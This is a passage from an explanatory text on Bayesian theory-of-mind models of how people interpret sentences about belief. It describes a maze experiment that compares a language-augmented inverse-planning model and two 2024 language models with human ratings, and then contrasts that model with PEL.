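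People may also evaluate explanations differently depending on whether the explanations refer to beliefs or preferences. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni asked people to judge explanations of other people's behaviour. People seemed to favour simple explanations that made the behaviour rational when the explanations concerned what someone liked, but simplicity no longer seemed to matter when they concerned what someone knew.

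### From sentences to probabilities

The model closest to Milch and Koller's combines inverse planning with a formal language for graded beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to predict how people judge sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key."

The player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. The maze also has two or three closed boxes that may contain keys. Neither the player nor the observer can see what is in a box until the player opens it.

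The formal language translates words about belief into conditions on the player's probabilities:

| Sentence about the player | Condition |
|---|---|
| believes that φ | probability of φ at least 0.75 |
| believes that φ must be true, or is certain of it | at least 0.95 |
| believes that φ is likely | at least 0.70 |
| believes that φ may be true | at least 0.30 |
| believes that φ might or could be true | at least 0.20 |
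| is uncertain whether φ | φ and "not φ" both below 0.70 |
| knows that φ | believes φ, and φ is true |
| believes that φ is more likely than ψ | probability of φ greater than that of ψ |

When "believes" comes before a word such as "might", only that word's threshold applies. PEL could express the first five rows by setting r to the threshold, but it has no general way to state the comparison in the last row.

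A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates the English sentences into this language, and a grammar restricts what it can write. It translated 91 per cent of 125 test sentences correctly. When Ying and colleagues had it write explicit probability comparisons instead, which look more like PEL formulas, it translated only 42 per cent correctly. The two notations can express the same things, but the first has a separate operator for each everyday word.

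### How the player plans

For each possible arrangement of the keys, the program finds the length of the shortest path to the gem after each available step. It then averages these lengths for each step, weighted by the player's probabilities for the arrangements, and models the player as exponentially more likely to choose steps with shorter averages.

Suppose the only key is in one of two boxes, three steps to the player's left with probability 0.7 or three steps to the right with probability 0.3. If the player first steps left, reaching the key takes three steps in total if it is on the left and five if it is on the right, an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. If the player first steps right, the average is 4.4. With the fitted β of about 2.8, the player goes left with probability about 0.91.

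This is an approximation, because each path is the shortest for someone who already knows where the key is. A player who found the left-hand box empty would have to walk six steps to the other one. Counting such detours, going left first takes 4.8 steps on average, and going right first takes 7.2. The approximate planner understates the advantage of going left, so an observer who uses it draws a weaker conclusion from seeing the player go left.

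The observer considers every combination of a gem, an initial belief and an arrangement of keys. After each step, he multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability that such a player would have taken that step. When a box is opened, he discards the arrangements that conflict with its contents and updates the player's beliefs in the same way.

An agent could hold infinitely many initial beliefs, so Ying and colleagues consider only those that divide three equal units of probability among the possible arrangements. With three arrangements there are ten such beliefs, and with four gems there are 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations of gem, arrangement and initial belief. The largest maze has 5,940 combinations.

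Under this simplification, the player's initial probability for any statement about the boxes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and only 1 reaches 0.70. "Likely", "believes" and "must" therefore all require certainty at the start of the game, although their thresholds range from 0.70 to 0.95. The experiment can't show which of these thresholds is right for initial beliefs.

### The maze experiment

Ying and colleagues made 20 maze animations and asked 42 people to write sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. After discarding unsuitable sentences, they had 469. For each maze, they chose five about initial beliefs and five about current beliefs, including some implausible ones from other mazes. Two other groups, of 104 and 94 people, then rated these sentences at several points in the animations.

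To compare the model with the ratings, Ying and colleagues assume that people treat each sentence as having an even chance of being true before they see any evidence. The predicted rating is

P(actions | sentence true) / [P(actions | sentence true) + P(actions | sentence false)].

This predicted rating differs from the probability that CreateNode gives for a formula. When Ben saw Ann drill but thought that she might hardly mind a dry well, he gave a probability of 0.735 to her being at least 60 per cent sure of oil. She would have drilled for certain if she had this belief and with probability 0.25 if she didn't, so under the even-chance assumption the predicted rating would be 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80. This assumption improved the fit with people's ratings, especially for sentences about initial beliefs.

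| Model | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 |
| Player heads straight for the gem without planning to fetch keys | 0.40 |
| Player already knows what is in the boxes | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, in its best version | 0.52 |

In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2 and finds it empty, then turns back towards box 3. At first, both people's ratings and the full model's favour the statement that the player believes box 3 is empty. Both ratings fall after she turns back. Ratings of the statement that she *initially* believed box 3 was empty also fall, but by less, because she may have changed her mind or may always have thought box 3 was just less likely than box 2 to contain something.

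Assuming that the player knows everything led to a very low correlation because the player had to search. An earlier study, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), made the same assumption about a player who did know what was in the boxes. With 18 mazes and 100 participants, its model's belief ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's.

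OpenAI's language model GPT-4o received a picture and a description of the player's moves, along with people's ratings of the other four sentences for the same maze. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people found implausible. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 0.23. Both models are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current language models would do.

### Agreement and accuracy

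A high correlation with people's ratings doesn't show that the model is right about the agent. The researchers designed the player's moves to suggest particular states of mind, and there was no real player whose beliefs they could check. If people and the model both overestimate how rational others are, they will agree and both be wrong. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that people may plan well when walking to food, but that observers may expect the same rationality in situations where people don't show it.

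Correlation also doesn't measure how far a model's ratings are from people's. With hand-made translations, the full maze model's correlation rises to 0.81, while the version without planning reaches 0.47. But their average distances from people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, are nearly equal, at 0.195 and 0.200. The full model's ratings were more certain than people's and were more often at the ends of the scale. The model is much better at predicting which sentences people find more plausible than at predicting the ratings themselves.

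Ying and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same ratings that they used to test the model, which could have inflated the result, though probably not by much. They started from values in earlier research on words for probability, and the fitting changed only two, raising "likely" from 0.60 to 0.70 and "uncertain" from 0.50 to 0.70. When they chose the thresholds to make the fit as bad as possible, the correlation was still 0.71.

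The short list of goals is a more serious limitation. The observer knows that the player wants one of four gems and that every step has the same cost. Ann's beliefs were impossible to identify because a change in them could be offset by a change in her utilities. That can't happen here, because a gem is worth the same wherever the keys are. If the player might also enjoy opening boxes, a detour to box 2 would be weaker evidence that she expected to find a key there.

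### Compared with PEL

Both methods model a single decision-maker who forgets nothing, but they differ in most other assumptions.

| Assumption | Milch and Koller | Ying and colleagues' maze model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial beliefs | a common prior | any belief on a list, including false ones |
| What the agent observes | known to everyone, unless the modeller adds nodes for doubt | known to the observer |
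| Planning | exact | approximate |
| Choice | always the best action | better actions are more likely |
| Preferences | known, apart from preference nodes | an unknown goal from a list of four, with known costs |
| Beliefs about beliefs | yes | no |
| Conditional beliefs | yes | no separate operator |
| Result | probability that a formula is true | strength of the evidence for a sentence |

The difference in initial beliefs matters most for what the observer can learn about the world. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, and a player walks straight past boxes 1 and 2 to box 3. In a PEL model, a rational player who had seen nothing would look into the boxes on her way. The observer therefore has to conclude that she has seen where the key is, and that it is in box 3. If the modeller hasn't allowed for the possibility that she has seen it, her walk has probability zero.

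In the maze model, the player may be confident and wrong. The program gives the same starting weight to every combination of initial belief and arrangement of keys, so her confidence is no evidence about where the key is. An observer who wants to use the player's actions to find the key needs an assumption that links her beliefs to the facts, as the common prior and observation sets do in PEL. But with that assumption, the observer will misread a player who is only guessing.

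People's use of the word "know" is in one respect closer to PEL than to the maze model. In a similar maze, a player walked confidently to box 3 but hadn't yet looked inside, and people tended to agree that she did not know which box had the red key. The maze model counts any true belief as knowledge, so it rated the same sentence below one half. Across all sentences about what the player initially knew, its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.31, even with hand-made translations. In PEL, a player can't be certain where the key is unless she has observed something that settles it, even if she happens to walk to the right box.
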